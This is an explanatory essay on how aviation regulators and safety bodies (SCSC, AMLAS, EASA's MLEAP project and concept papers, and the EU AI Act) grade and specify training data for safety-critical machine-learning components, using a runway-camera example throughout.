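Aviation graded data by its importance to safety long before anyone proposed to certify a neural network. Annex 15 to the Chicago Convention, which sets the international rules on aeronautical information, sorts navigation data into three classes. Under the definition reproduced by SCSC, data are critical if using a corrupted value would, with high probability, put the aircraft's continued safe flight and landing severely at risk, with the potential for catastrophe. For essential data the probability of the same outcome is low, and for routine data it is very low. The older version of the scheme allowed corruption in no more than one item in 100 million for critical data, one in 100,000 for essential data and one in 1,000 for routine data.

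All three classes concern the same catastrophe and differ only in how likely a corrupted value is to cause it. In effect, they subdivide the catastrophic row of the SCSC matrix, where DSALs vary least. The tolerated rate of corruption varies by a factor of 100,000 across the classes, but the corresponding DSALs would be roughly 4, 4 and 3.

Aviation can make such fine distinctions because its numbers concern only whether a value has changed since someone surveyed or approved it, which computers are good at checking. A 32-bit checksum, a short code calculated from the data, misses about one in four billion random corruptions. But a checksum can only show that a label is unaltered, not that it was right to begin with or that the data set contains enough examples of fog.

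Applying the old numbers to labels would require people to check the labels. If a reviewer checks *n* randomly chosen labels and finds no errors, the error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that a set meets the routine figure therefore means checking about 3,000 labels without finding an error, which is feasible, but the critical figure would require 300 million. SCSC's unnumbered levels are less precise, but nobody could demonstrate the precision of the old numbers for most training sets.

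The schemes also attach their grades to different things. Annex 15 fixes a class for each type of item, so the position of a runway threshold is critical whoever uses it. This suits publishers who cannot know all their customers. A DSAL, by contrast, applies to a particular use of the data. The seller of the pretraining set cannot know all its customers either, and SCSC says that a producer in this position should make assumptions about its possible users and state the integrity to which it produced the data. The buyer then has to check whether that integrity is good enough, but the seller in the example has not stated any.

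### Whose judgement?

Two competent assessors can grade the same data differently, because the boundary between "some" and "many" people checking is a matter of opinion and there is no agreed measure of how much training data is enough. SCSC acknowledges the lack of such a measure in its advice on machine learning.

Its health example also shows how far a judgement can depend on who makes it. Before grading any data, each organisation answers a questionnaire of eight questions about its overall data risk, which helps to determine how much effort it will make. The manufacturer of the records system scores 26 and the health organisation buying it scores 43, which puts them in different risk bands even though the patients face the same hazards. Ten points of the 17-point difference come from one question, about responsibility for data safety, because the manufacturer plans to sell on terms that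 leave final responsibility for patients with the buyer. The questionnaire does ask each organisation for its own perspective, and SCSC suggests that both parties might complete it and compare their answers, which a certifier would be wise to insist on seeing.

Sometimes people discover only after an accident that a whole operation depended on certain data. SCSC calls these "Pudding Lane data", after the street where the Great Fire of London began. An assessor cannot know to give such data a high grade if nobody has noticed the dependency. Measuring how much a trained model changes when developers remove or alter some of its data might reveal a few such cases.

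### One good rating outweighs four bad ones

The rule of the lowest rating can go wrong, as the bought-in pretraining set shows. The developer cannot inspect how the seller made the set and cannot easily correct it, yet it gets the same grade as the ordinary runway images because one factor, proximity, is rated Low. If the assessor had rated proximity Medium, the set would have moved up a level in both aircraft.

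SCSC admits that taking the lowest rating may seem counter-intuitive, but responds that assessors may use only the factors that are valid for the risk in question, so a defence that exists only on paper cannot lower the rating. Probability theory also gives this rule some support. For an accident to happen, the error must occur, escape detection, go uncorrected and affect something that matters. The chance of all four happening is no greater than the chance of the least likely one, so a single strong defence can make an accident unlikely.

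The reasoning is sound if the Low rating is correct, but a single mistaken Low can lower the grade. Suppose all five factors are truly Medium, and an assessor mistakenly rates each one Low one time in ten, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is rated Low is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Mistakenly rating a factor High hardly matters, because all five would have to be rated High to raise the grade. A certifier should therefore ask for the strongest evidence for the lowest rating.

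SCSC offers two alternatives for projects that want to take all the factors into account. The first scores each factor 0 for Low, 1 for Medium or 2 for High and adds up the scores. A total of 0 to 2 is Low, 3 to 6 is Medium and anything above 6 is High. The second multiplies each score by a weight before adding. The illustrative weights are 1.5 for proximity, 1.0 for dependency, 1.3 for prevention, 0.7 for detection and 0.5 for correction. In SCSC's example, High proximity adds 3 points, Medium dependency adds 1 and High prevention adds 2.6. Detection and correction are both Low and add nothing, so the total is 6.6.

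Putting the same five ratings through the default rule as well gives three different answers.

| Method | Result | Likelihood | Level if major | Level if catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest rating | Low | Low | 2 | 3 |
| Plain sum | 5 | Medium | 3 | 4 |
| Weighted sum | 6.6 | High | 4 | 4 |

For a major outcome, the choice of method can change the grade by two levels, which is also the difference between the grades of the ordinary and rare-weather images. A project may choose its own method as long as it records the choice in its data safety management plan. It should do this before grading any data, because a developer who already knows the grades from all three methods has a reason to prefer the one that requires the least work.

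### Why two level 2 data sets don't make a level 4

Aircraft designers can sometimes develop two independent functions that do the same job to a lower assurance level than a single function would need, because both would have to fail together. The same reasoning may not apply to data, where it would mean treating two modestly assured image sets as equal to one excellent set.

SCSC rules this out for two reasons. First, it would count independence twice, because a second, independent source of information reduces the system's dependency on the first, and the assessor already accounts for that when rating dependency. Second, independence is a feature of the system's architecture, so designers should make the trade between functions in the architecture and then grade the data again for the new design.

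Suppose the designers add a radar that also detects obstacles in fog. Dependency on the rare-weather images falls from High to Medium, and in the single-seat aircraft the images' level falls from 4 to 3. Lowering it again because there are now two detectors would count the radar twice. In the airliner the level stays at 4, because the matrix assigns the same level to High and Medium likelihood when the outcome is catastrophic.

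The case for combining levels is even weaker when two data sets train one network. The camera and the radar each produce an answer, and a disagreement between them can warn the pilot of an error. The real and synthetic fog images train the same weights, which produce a single answer, so there is no second answer to reveal an error caused by bad examples in either set. If the developer built the simulator's fog from the real images, the two sets may also contain the same mistakes.

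## Why are requirements for data hard to write?

A developer who grades the foggy runway images at level 4 knows that the images need rigorous checks, but not yet what to check them against. The developer must therefore write data requirements, which are checkable statements of the contents or properties a data set must have. "The images shall include fog" is checkable, but a single foggy image would satisfy it.

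Engineers who build perception systems also find data requirements hard to write. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people, eight from five companies and two academics with industrial experience. Six described missing requirements for the variety of the data or missing criteria for its completeness. One wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Another pointed out that requiring images to contain a road does not specify what kind of road. Five said the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance.

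Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023), in *Automotive Perception Software Development*, heard similar complaints in seven group interviews with 19 people from three carmakers, a supplier and a labelling company. The engineers had no common measure of how varied a data set is and no guidelines for choosing and labelling data. A companion paper, *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), draws on the same interviews, so it is not independent confirmation.

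The most recent of these studies focuses on the instructions companies give to people who label images. For *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) held 19 interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations. They found ambiguous instructions, rare cases that no instruction covered, requirements that kept changing, inconsistency between teams, and too little money and staff. All three teams picked interviewees for their expertise, so their studies don't show how common the problems they report are.

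### Specifying what nobody can specify

Banks and Ashmore think machine learning makes sense mainly where nobody can specify the software's behaviour exactly. In those cases nobody can write exact data requirements either, because a data set that fixed the right answer for every possible image would itself be a full specification.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) warn in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that leaving the requirements implicit in the examples creates a serious problem for rare events such as accidents, because developers still have to show that the system controls the risk of those events. Leaving them implicit may work for ordinary conditions.

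The best reply is that a partial requirement can still be useful. A developer who cannot define runway debris can still require pictures of it at night. AMLAS, a University of York method for building a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), takes this approach. It has four kinds of data requirement:

- **Relevance:** how closely the data must match the intended operating domain and equipment.
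- **Completeness:** which variations in the operating domain the data must cover.
- **Accuracy:** how far labels and measurements may deviate from the truth.
- **Balance:** how the examples must be distributed between classes, or between other features that matter.

In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) illustrate their method with a hypothetical detector that recognises stop signs for a self-driving car on British roads. They start with a safety requirement that the detector must correctly find any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the video frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. They turn this and two related requirements into a minimum score for the network of 0.90, on a scale that combines finding, identifying and locating objects. The network must meet that minimum as six conditions vary, including rain, fog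 and damage to the sign. They then derive five data requirements from these performance requirements.

| Kind | Requirement | How the example meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images are sufficiently representative of those from the car's own camera | Another camera took them, with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| Relevance | All road signs in the images are ones found on UK roads | The images come from Germany, so the developers must remove those with irrelevant signs |
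| Accuracy | The box drawn around a stop sign contains the whole sign, including any hidden part | Trained staff draw the boxes, and someone checks a random sample |
| Balance | Every sign in the Highway Code has the same number of examples | The developers merge some wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs |
| Completeness | There are examples of every viable combination of the six conditions | Heavy rain is too rare, so the developers add synthetic images |

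Each of these is far easier to write than a definition of a stop sign, but each runs into one of the difficulties below.

### Conditions multiply

In the stop-sign example, rain, fog and the angle of glare have four possible values each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage have three each. That makes 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. At ten images per combination, the developer would need 17,280 images of stop signs alone. Eight conditions with five values each would give 390,625 combinations.

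Software testers commonly reduce such numbers through pairwise coverage, a standard method of choosing cases so that every value of each condition occurs at least once with every value of each other condition. The stop signs would need at least 16 cases, because two conditions with four values each already have 16 pairs. The larger example would need slightly more than 25, because 25 cases can cover all the pairs for at most six conditions with five values each.

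Pairwise coverage leaves out dangers that arise only when three or more conditions coincide. Paterson and colleagues give fog, an obscured sign and low light together as an example of a combination that human drivers or earlier autonomous systems find especially hard. A pairwise set must include dense fog in the dark, a half-hidden sign in dense fog and a half-hidden sign in the dark, but these can be three different images, none of which shows all three conditions. The stop-sign example has 847 three-way combinations. Each image shows 20, so a set of 16 images shows at most 320.

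One image per pair is also far too few to train a network, and one correct answer on a foggy image is little evidence that the network will get the next one right. Pairwise coverage is therefore better treated as a minimum. Experts can add the three-way combinations they know to be dangerous, and the developer can require more images for the most important cases.

Someone still has to decide which combinations are "viable", and if they wrongly dismiss one as impossible, the requirement will not cover it. Someone must also decide where "medium" fog ends and "high" fog begins. The published example gives no visibility in metres and no minimum number of images.

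### A representative set has little fog

If fog is present during 1% of operation, a representative set of 10,000 runway images contains about 100 foggy ones. Suppose the developer decides that covering fog properly takes 1,000 foggy images. Keeping the set representative would then require 100,000 images, nearly all of them taken in clear weather. Adding 900 foggy images to the original set requires far fewer new images, but fog then makes up about 9% of the set, roughly nine times its share of operation.

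This matters as soon as somebody quotes a single score. If the network fails on 1% of clear images and 10% of foggy ones, it fails on 1.8% of the enlarged set but on only 1.1% of the images it meets in operation. The developer can resolve the conflict by reporting each condition separately and then weighting the results by how often the conditions occur:

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 10% = 1.09%.

The calculation needs a reliable figure for how often fog occurs. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable*, the report of a 2022–2024 research project, lists the lack of such information among the major difficulties. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis wrote the report for the agency, and the conclusions are their own.

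The contractors encountered the conflict in recordings of air traffic control, which developers use to train speech recognition. Women had spoken 25% of the samples but make up 4.9% of all pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians, so the recordings were not representative by that comparison. Women had spoken 5.6% of the pilots' samples, close to the reference figure of about 5%, but half of the controllers' samples, compared with a reference figure of 20%.

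A developer who took the result literally would delete recordings of women controllers, which could make the system worse at understanding them. The contractors say they produced the scores to demonstrate the method, not to judge the data. A better requirement would set a minimum for each group of speakers and use weighting to account for the real proportions.

AMLAS partly avoids the conflict by setting different requirements for data sets with different uses. Paterson and colleagues want the data for developing the network to be balanced and complete, but they exempt the verification data from both requirements. The verification data should over-represent realistic cases likely to cause trouble, so a raw score on them is not an estimate of the failure rate in service.

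### Is a construction worker a pedestrian?

Some labelling instructions in Saeeda and colleagues' study did not say whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. If labellers disagree, the network receives contradictory examples. Banks and Ashmore's drone had a similar problem, because identical readings could mean "landing" or "in the air". The remedy for the drone was another sensor, but the labelling problem requires someone to decide whether construction workers count as pedestrians and write that in the instructions.

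One data scientist told Saeeda and colleagues that guidelines cannot be both concise and complete. Another interviewee said people differ in how they interpret an instruction to mark only the visible parts of an object. Paterson and colleagues instead require the box around a stop sign to contain the whole sign, even where something hides part of it. This rule is clear, but the labeller has to guess where the hidden edge is, so two careful people can still draw different boxes.

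Experts can reduce such disagreements by discussing them. The AMLAS guidance by Hawkins and colleagues cites a study by Krause and others in which three retinal specialists labelled medical images. When the researchers replaced the specialists' majority vote with labels the three had agreed on by adjudication, the same model's errors fell by 30%. A data requirement can therefore specify how people must settle disagreements as well as how accurate the labels must be.

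Adjudication by three specialists is expensive. Saeeda and colleagues' interviewees described labelling as low-paid work that does not attract experts, and some reported that teams had halved their manual checks to save money. One estimated that correcting mistakes caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labelling properly would have. Grading the data by importance helps developers decide where to spend money. The runway developer, for example, could pay for adjudication of the fog images and have one person label most of the clear ones.

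Labelling rules also change during a project. When a team adds a new property, it has to send finished batches back for correction, and some labellers may keep using the old rules. Each label should record which version of the rules the labeller followed, because otherwise an assessor can't tell a mistaken label from one that follows an outdated definition.

### The network may use something else

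Developers write requirements about features they believe are important, but a network can rely on others. The AMLAS guidance gives the example of a DeepMind model that predicts acute kidney failure. Men supplied 93.6% of its training data. A requirement for equal numbers of sick and healthy patients could not have revealed this imbalance, because it does not cover sex.

The German images in the stop-sign example could cause a similar problem. Once the developers remove the signs not used in Britain, the set satisfies the requirement. But Germans drive on the right, and most of their road signs stand on that side. A network trained on these images might learn to associate stop signs with the right of the picture, whereas in Britain they are usually on the left. None of the five requirements covers the side of the road. Mirroring the images would move the signs to the left but also reverse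 the word STOP.

A network can also fail to learn from data added to meet a requirement. The MLEAP contractors enlarged a set of photographs of aircraft damage with altered copies. According to slides presented by EASA (2024), the pattern of neuron activity in the network did not change, and the contractors concluded that it had not learned from the additions. A count of the images would still have shown an improvement. The evidence is weak because, as Ashmore and Banks warned, nobody understands well how neuron activity relates to behaviour. But it is a good reason to check whether extra data have any effect before giving a developer credit for them.

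The remedy is to return to the data after training. In a group interview, an engineer told Heyn and colleagues that the engineer's team used the model's uncertainty estimates to choose what data to collect next. In the *MLEAP* executive summary, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues similarly recommend starting from the operating domain and then using the trained model to correct the data set.

A certifier may be uneasy about requirements that change after the developer has seen the results. The developer should record every change and the reason for it. If test images prompted a change, the developer should use new images for the final test.

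### How much is enough depends on the model

Statistical learning theory offers a way to calculate how many examples a developer needs. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data of the same kind. The MLEAP report gives the general form as

gap ≤ √((C + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of training examples, C measures the complexity of the model, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. To keep the gap below a chosen value ε, the developer therefore needs

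n ≥ (C + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

Suppose the developer wants a gap of at most five percentage points and accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance that the bound fails. The formula requires about 403,000 images for a network with a complexity of 1,000, and about 4 million for one with a complexity of 10,000. The more complex network needs ten times as many images even though the runway, the weather and the risk are the same. These numbers are only illustrative, because the general form omits constants that vary between bounds.

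For large networks, the calculation gives no useful limit. With a complexity of 1 million and 10,000 images, the gap could be as large as 10, or 1,000 percentage points. Galibert and colleagues report that when the contractors tried such bounds on aviation systems, the results were precise for moderately sized networks and inconclusive for deep ones. A developer therefore can't use such bounds to justify a requirement like "the training set shall contain 400,000 images" for a deep network.

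A practical alternative is to train the network on a quarter of the fog images, then half, then all of them, and measure the error on separate foggy images each time. If the error is still falling, the developer needs more images. If it has levelled off above the target, more images of the same kind are unlikely to help, and the network may be too simple or the labels inconsistent. The data requirement then sets a target error and a rule for when to stop collecting, instead of a fixed number of images. This requirement applies only to the network used in the trial, so the developer has to repeat the trial if the network changes.

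### What the AMLAS requirements still lack

The strength of AMLAS is that an assessor can see where a requirement comes from. In the stop-sign example, the requirement for images taken in fog comes from the requirement that the network function in fog, which comes from the need to stop at junctions. Developers must also justify in a report why the data requirements are sufficient. This would help the engineers who complained to Heyn and colleagues that data selection had become disconnected from requirements.

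"Sufficiently representative" has no threshold, so it would not help an engineer decide how much of the data should be in darkness. One image would be enough for each viable combination. The balance requirement is exact, but Paterson and colleagues give no safety reason for treating every sign equally. Missing a stop sign at a busy junction is usually worse than missing a warning about deer. When the developers in the example found too few wildlife signs, they merged several into one class. That may be sensible, but the set no longer contains equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code, so they should have changed the requirement as well.

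A stricter version might require at least 200 images of stop signs after dark, in fog with visibility below 100 metres, taken at no fewer than 20 junctions and on at least ten nights. An assessor could check every part of it. The minimum numbers of junctions and nights would stop the developer from meeting it with 200 nearly identical frames from one video. The developer would still have to justify the numbers, for instance with the training trials described above, and could raise them for data with a higher DSAL.

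### Measuring completeness and representativeness

A certifier can easily check how many images a data set contains, but would also like to know whether the set is complete and representative. The MLEAP contractors looked for tools that could measure this. They considered more than 80 methods, selected about 20, and tried them on simple data sets before moving to three aviation applications: the speech recordings, the photographs of aircraft damage, and a collision-avoidance system for drones called ACAS Xu.

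| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Reduces each image to a point on a chart, so that gaps become visible | Altered copies of the damage photographs filled the chart more densely, but over a smaller area |
| Search for uncovered combinations | Lists combinations of conditions that have too few examples | Suits short lists of conditions; the answer depends on the chosen threshold |
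| Speech similarity | Converts recordings into lists of numbers in order to compare their meaning | None of the four conversions tried captured meaning |
| Cleanlab, a label-checking tool | Flags labels that a trained model confidently contradicts | Raised three alarms on the damage photographs, all false |
| Boundary conditioning | Compares the network's confidence in its best and second-best answers | Gave a usable range for handwritten digits but not for dents in aircraft |
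| Comparison with a reference population | Compares each group's share of the data with its share in operation | Works for any kind of data, but relies on experts and good reference figures |

Several of these results need interpretation. The contractors took the denser chart to mean that the data set had become more complete, and the smaller area to mean that it had become less representative. But the project defines completeness as covering the whole operating domain, so the smaller area could just as well mean that the set had become less complete.

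Cleanlab's false alarms are not a fair test of the tool, because the contractors had to run it on photographs already used to train or tune the network. There were too few test photographs, with only three of lightning strikes. Cleanlab did find 143 near-duplicates among 3,659 training photographs of dents, which helps avoid counting them as separate evidence.

The result of a check on data can depend heavily on a choice made before any measurement, as it did for ACAS Xu. Its data come from official tables that cover its whole operating domain, so the contractors knew the set was complete. To check whether it was representative, they divided the distance to the other aircraft into four bands, from "extreme risk" to "safe", and chose the boundaries arbitrarily. About 95% of the 94 million entries fell into the "safe" band and none into the "average risk" band. The contractors concluded that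 the problem was the bands rather than the data, but they declined to redraw the bands to fit the data because people who understand collisions should set the boundaries.

EASA's contractors conclude that nobody yet has a consistent, absolute way to assess whether a data set is complete or representative. They identified more than fifteen factors that influence these properties, and no method they tested could isolate the effect of any of them. Comparing two data sets is easier, but it does not show whether either is good enough to use. They recommend combining several methods, before and after training.

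One suggested first step is for developers to document how they addressed completeness and representativeness, including which methods they chose and why, and for experts to judge whether this is sufficient. The experts should start by reviewing the list of conditions the data must cover, because counting examples can show whether each listed condition is covered but not whether the list is missing any.

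## What do regulators now ask of data, and do they grade data sets separately?

EASA is interested in research such as MLEAP because its own guidance already asks developers to show that their data are complete and representative. The amount of evidence and rigour it requires depends on the importance of the software or hardware item that contains the model. Unlike the Safety-Critical Systems Club's data safety assurance levels (DSALs), EASA's guidance does not grade each data set separately. Neither do the EU's AI Act, US draft guidance on medicines or the international specification for road vehicles, though they differ in how much they let a developer treat some data more strictly than the rest.

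### Learning assurance and the second V

In March 2024 EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which shows developers what it expects to ask for once formal rules exist. Until then, the agency can apply parts of the paper to individual certification projects.

EASA keeps development assurance, aviation's usual requirements-based method, for the whole system but thinks the method needs significant changes for the parts that learn. It therefore proposes "learning assurance", all the planned work that justifies confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The finished component must reach its required performance, maintain it on data it was not trained on, and withstand adverse conditions. Good data are a large part of this, but EASA also wants evidence about the training process and the trained model, and it does not go as far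 as certifying software mainly through its data.

Engineers often draw development as a V. They break requirements down into a design on the left side and test each level of the design on the right. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes EASA's version as the same V with extra steps for training the model and verifying the learning process, which turn the V into a W. For the runway camera, the four strokes of the W would be roughly these:

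1. The developers write requirements for the camera's learned component, including its operational design domain and its data. They then collect, label and prepare the images.
2. They train the network and judge it on the test set.
3. They convert the trained network into the version that will run on the aircraft, which EASA calls the inference model.
4. They judge that version on the test set again, check that the data were appropriate, and verify the whole component against its requirements.

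The second round of testing is needed because conversion can change the network's behaviour, for instance if the aircraft's computer stores the weights less precisely. The developers therefore rely on the test set twice. If the set has no deer in fog, neither round will show whether the network misses them.

### Eight objectives for data

The work on data starts with objective DA-04, in which EASA asks for written requirements for all the data used to train, test and verify the model. These must cover the data's relevance, origin, labelling, format, accuracy, resolution, traceability, protection against corruption, completeness and representativeness, and state how independent the data sets are of each other.

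EASA's suggested way of meeting DA-04 starts from ED-76A, the European edition of the navigation-database standard DO-200B. Xwing had proposed the same precedent for training data in 2021. The navigation standard includes an assurance level among the qualities to specify for data, but the corresponding entry in EASA's list is integrity, the assurance that nothing has corrupted the data, with no level attached.

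Eight data-management objectives then cover the data from collection to a final check. The last column shows what appears to happen at level D, the lowest level with any safety effect.

| Objective | What EASA expects of the developer | At level D |
|---|---|---|
| DM-01 | Identify sources and collect data that fit the operational design domain and the data requirements | Required |
| DM-02 | Ensure that the labels meet the data requirements | Required |
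| DM-03 | Define how to prepare the data | Required |
| DM-04 | Define and document cleaning and formatting, such as filling gaps or removing outliers | Optional |
| DM-05 | Document any conversion into more useful inputs, such as positions and times into speeds | Optional |
| DM-06 | Divide the data into separate training, validation and test sets | Required |
| DM-07 | Verify the data against the requirements throughout | Required |
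| DM-08 | Confirm that the operational design domain and all the data sets were appropriate | Optional |

Under DM-01, developers may fill gaps with altered copies of existing data or with synthetic data, and they may also buy data. If they cannot trace purchased data to its original source, EASA lets them treat a later stage as the origin, provided they explain how the source was managed up to that point. The runway camera's pretraining photographs would not meet this condition, because their seller does not provide that explanation.

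DM-07 is the most demanding of the eight because it includes completeness. EASA suggests dividing each condition in the operational design domain into bands, which turns the domain into a grid, and counting the examples in each cell. With six conditions and ten bands for each, the grid has a million cells, and 100,000 images would leave at least 900,000 of them empty. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) says that producing evidence of completeness for complex domains is a significant engineering hurdle.

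The agency sets no minimum number of images per cell and lets the developer choose the width of the bands. A developer can therefore use narrow bands for visibility, where small differences in fog matter, and wide bands for the time of day. This is one of the few places where the importance of particular data can affect the evidence.

EASA also tells developers to decide how to verify representativeness before they choose a technique, to avoid justifying a result after the fact. The MLEAP contractors followed a similar rule when they declined to redraw the distance bands for ACAS Xu. For traceability, developers must be able to link each data set to its source through every intermediate version and repeat each operation along the way.

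A developer with too few foggy images could instead limit the network to good visibility, even if the aircraft also flies in worse, because EASA allows the learned component's operational design domain to be narrower than the operational domain of the whole system. Experts in both the aircraft system and the learned component should review the list of conditions, their ranges and how they depend on each other.

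### What a lower level relaxes

The objectives that apply depend on the assurance level of the item containing the model, which comes from the safety assessment, and on the AI level, which reflects how much authority the system has. At Level 1, a person makes every decision with the system's help. At Level 2, the system can act automatically, but a person oversees it and can override it. EASA treats the assurance level and the AI level as largely independent because a system that only advises a pilot can still be critical to safety.

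For each assurance level, EASA's table marks an objective as required, required with independence (usually a check by someone who did not do the work), or left to the developer's discretion. Objectives DM-04, DM-05 and DM-08 appear to be discretionary at level D and at the two lowest levels for air traffic software. Providing a generalisation bound also appears to be discretionary at those levels, and deep networks can seldom provide a useful one.

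Making DM-04 and DM-05 optional has a limited effect, because DM-03 still requires a level D developer to define how the data is prepared, and DM-07 still requires them to trace each version to its source. An assessor could therefore still discover that someone had removed the strangest images as outliers, even though those may be rare cases the network needs.

Losing DM-08 matters more because it has developers revisit the operational design domain and the data after they have seen what the network does, when they may notice a condition that the original list left out. Experts still review that list at level D, but they do so before training.

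This grading covers a narrow range. For supervised learning, EASA will initially accept no aircraft items at levels A or B, because experience is limited and methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives do not yet exist. That leaves level C, where an aircraft developer must meet all eight data objectives, and level D, where the developer must meet five. For air traffic software, EASA will initially accept only the two lowest levels, so developers must meet the same five objectives at either level. Aircraft systems that learn without labels may go no higher than level D.

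EASA also does not yet let designers lower the assurance level of an item in a learned component by adding an independent function, as they sometimes can in conventional systems.

### One level for five data sets

If the safety assessment puts the runway camera at level C, the ordinary, rare-weather, synthetic, pretraining and test images must all meet the same eight objectives, even though their DSALs ranged from 2 to 4 in the single-seat aircraft. Grading the data can help the developer decide which images to check more thoroughly than EASA requires, such as the fog images, but it doesn't let the developer check the clear-weather images below that standard.

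The data requirements can still differ. EASA expects developers to specify accuracy, resolution and the other qualities separately for each type of data that represents a condition in the operational design domain. A developer could therefore require adjudicated labels for data collected in fog and accept single labels for data collected in clear weather, if both are good enough for the intended use.

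EASA comes closest to grading individual data requirements in its treatment of derived requirements, which developers cannot always trace to a higher-level requirement. Some data requirements are derived. Developers must identify the function each derived requirement supports and give the requirement that function's failure class. For example, if one camera both warned of obstacles and recorded the runway's condition for maintenance staff, a requirement for images of deer could get a more severe class than one for images of faded paint.

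The runway camera in the example has only one function, so every data requirement would probably get the same class. Even if it had two, EASA's table would set the data objectives by the level of the item. Safety engineers could use the class to see what an error in the data could contribute to, but it would not change the amount of evidence required.

The test set does get special treatment because of its role. EASA wants stricter independence requirements for it in more critical applications, and would ideally have developers build it from real data, with synthetic data only where appropriate. But the guidance is inconsistent on overlap. Under a note on DA-04, a low-criticality application could share some data between the training and test sets. Under the advice on DM-07, the test set in a safety-related application should share no data point with the training or validation set. A level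 D system is both low in criticality and safety-related, so its developer could cite either passage. The stricter one is the better choice because any overlap weakens the test.

EASA applies logic closer to that of DSALs to AI-based tools. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposed that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but that if people rely on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. SCSC considers much the same factors for data when it rates dependency and detection. If an AI tool labelled the fog images, EASA might therefore assess how much the developer relies on the tool, but the labels would only have to meet the requirements for the item.

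### What Proposed Issue 03 changes

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. Issue 02 covers only machine learning, mainly supervised learning. Proposed Issue 03 adds symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. It also adds Level 3, "advanced automation", in which the person may be remote or absent.

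The objectives have new numbers, which *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes as made up of technology, phase and number. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) lists DM-07 alongside what appears to be its new number, SU-DM-06, and gives both the same wording. An assessor comparing documents from before and after June 2026 will need to match the old numbers to the new ones.

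Regulators still assign assurance levels to systems rather than to individual data sets. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the opening chapters, explains that each AI system or subsystem gets an assurance level, which determines the depth of scrutiny. EASA's September paper likewise ties the assurance effort to the safety risk and to how far people rely on the system.

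The blog post also describes a new exception that could affect data requirements. If an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, its developer could ask an EASA board to lower the required level by one. The exception would not apply to the most catastrophic failures and could not take a system below a set minimum. If the final version keeps Issue 02's pattern and allows a move from level C to level D, three data objectives would become optional because the system improves safety, without any evidence that its data need less scrutiny.

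### From guidance to binding rules

Neither issue of the concept paper is law. The binding rules are being developed in a separate rulemaking task, and its terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02. So for now, developers can learn more about the coming rules from the older issue than from the newer one.

EASA published the first draft, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The agency describes it as detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The draft covers Levels 1 and 2 (Unmanned Airspace, 2025).

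EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, that the draft would require organisations to define the operational domain and ensure that training, validation and test data accurately represent it. They would also have to trace the data, keep the data sets independent, control their quality, label them where necessary, continue to verify them and manage bias. Learning would happen only offline, and developers would introduce updated models through a controlled and documented process.

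These duties and the grading closely follow the objectives in Issue 02. EASA told Halldale that it classifies systems by their authority and uses their effect on safety as an additional criterion for adjusting assurance. It will also limit how critical the first AI systems can be. It did not mention a separate grade for data sets.

The draft sets out a general framework, so it would not by itself make these duties binding on the maker of a runway camera. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is to link the framework to the existing rules for each area of aviation. Comments on the first draft closed in March 2026. On 10 September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses.

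Developers will also need accepted ways of meeting the rules. EASA expects to take some of these from the industry standard ED-324/ARP6983. In October, *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) listed that standard as a draft due for publication on 31 December 2026.

### The AI Act has one threshold

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 sets data requirements only for high-risk systems and does not scale those requirements by severity. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must manage the data in a way that suits the system's purpose, and record the data's origins, preparation and labelling, along with any assumptions they made. They must also look for gaps, and for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights.

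Words such as "sufficiently" and "as far as possible" leave room for judgement, so a provider could reasonably take more care with data that matter more. But Article 10 does not require this, and one provision works against it by allowing data sets to meet the required qualities either individually or in combination. A large set with few foggy images and a small foggy set could therefore satisfy the article together. This is sensible for coverage but riskier for accuracy, because thousands of good labels on clear images do not correct bad labels on foggy ones. SCSC, by contrast, does not allow two modestly assured data sets to count as one excellent set.

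The EU has postponed these duties through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). For the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and border control, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in products covered by Annex I, which lists the EU's product-safety laws, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

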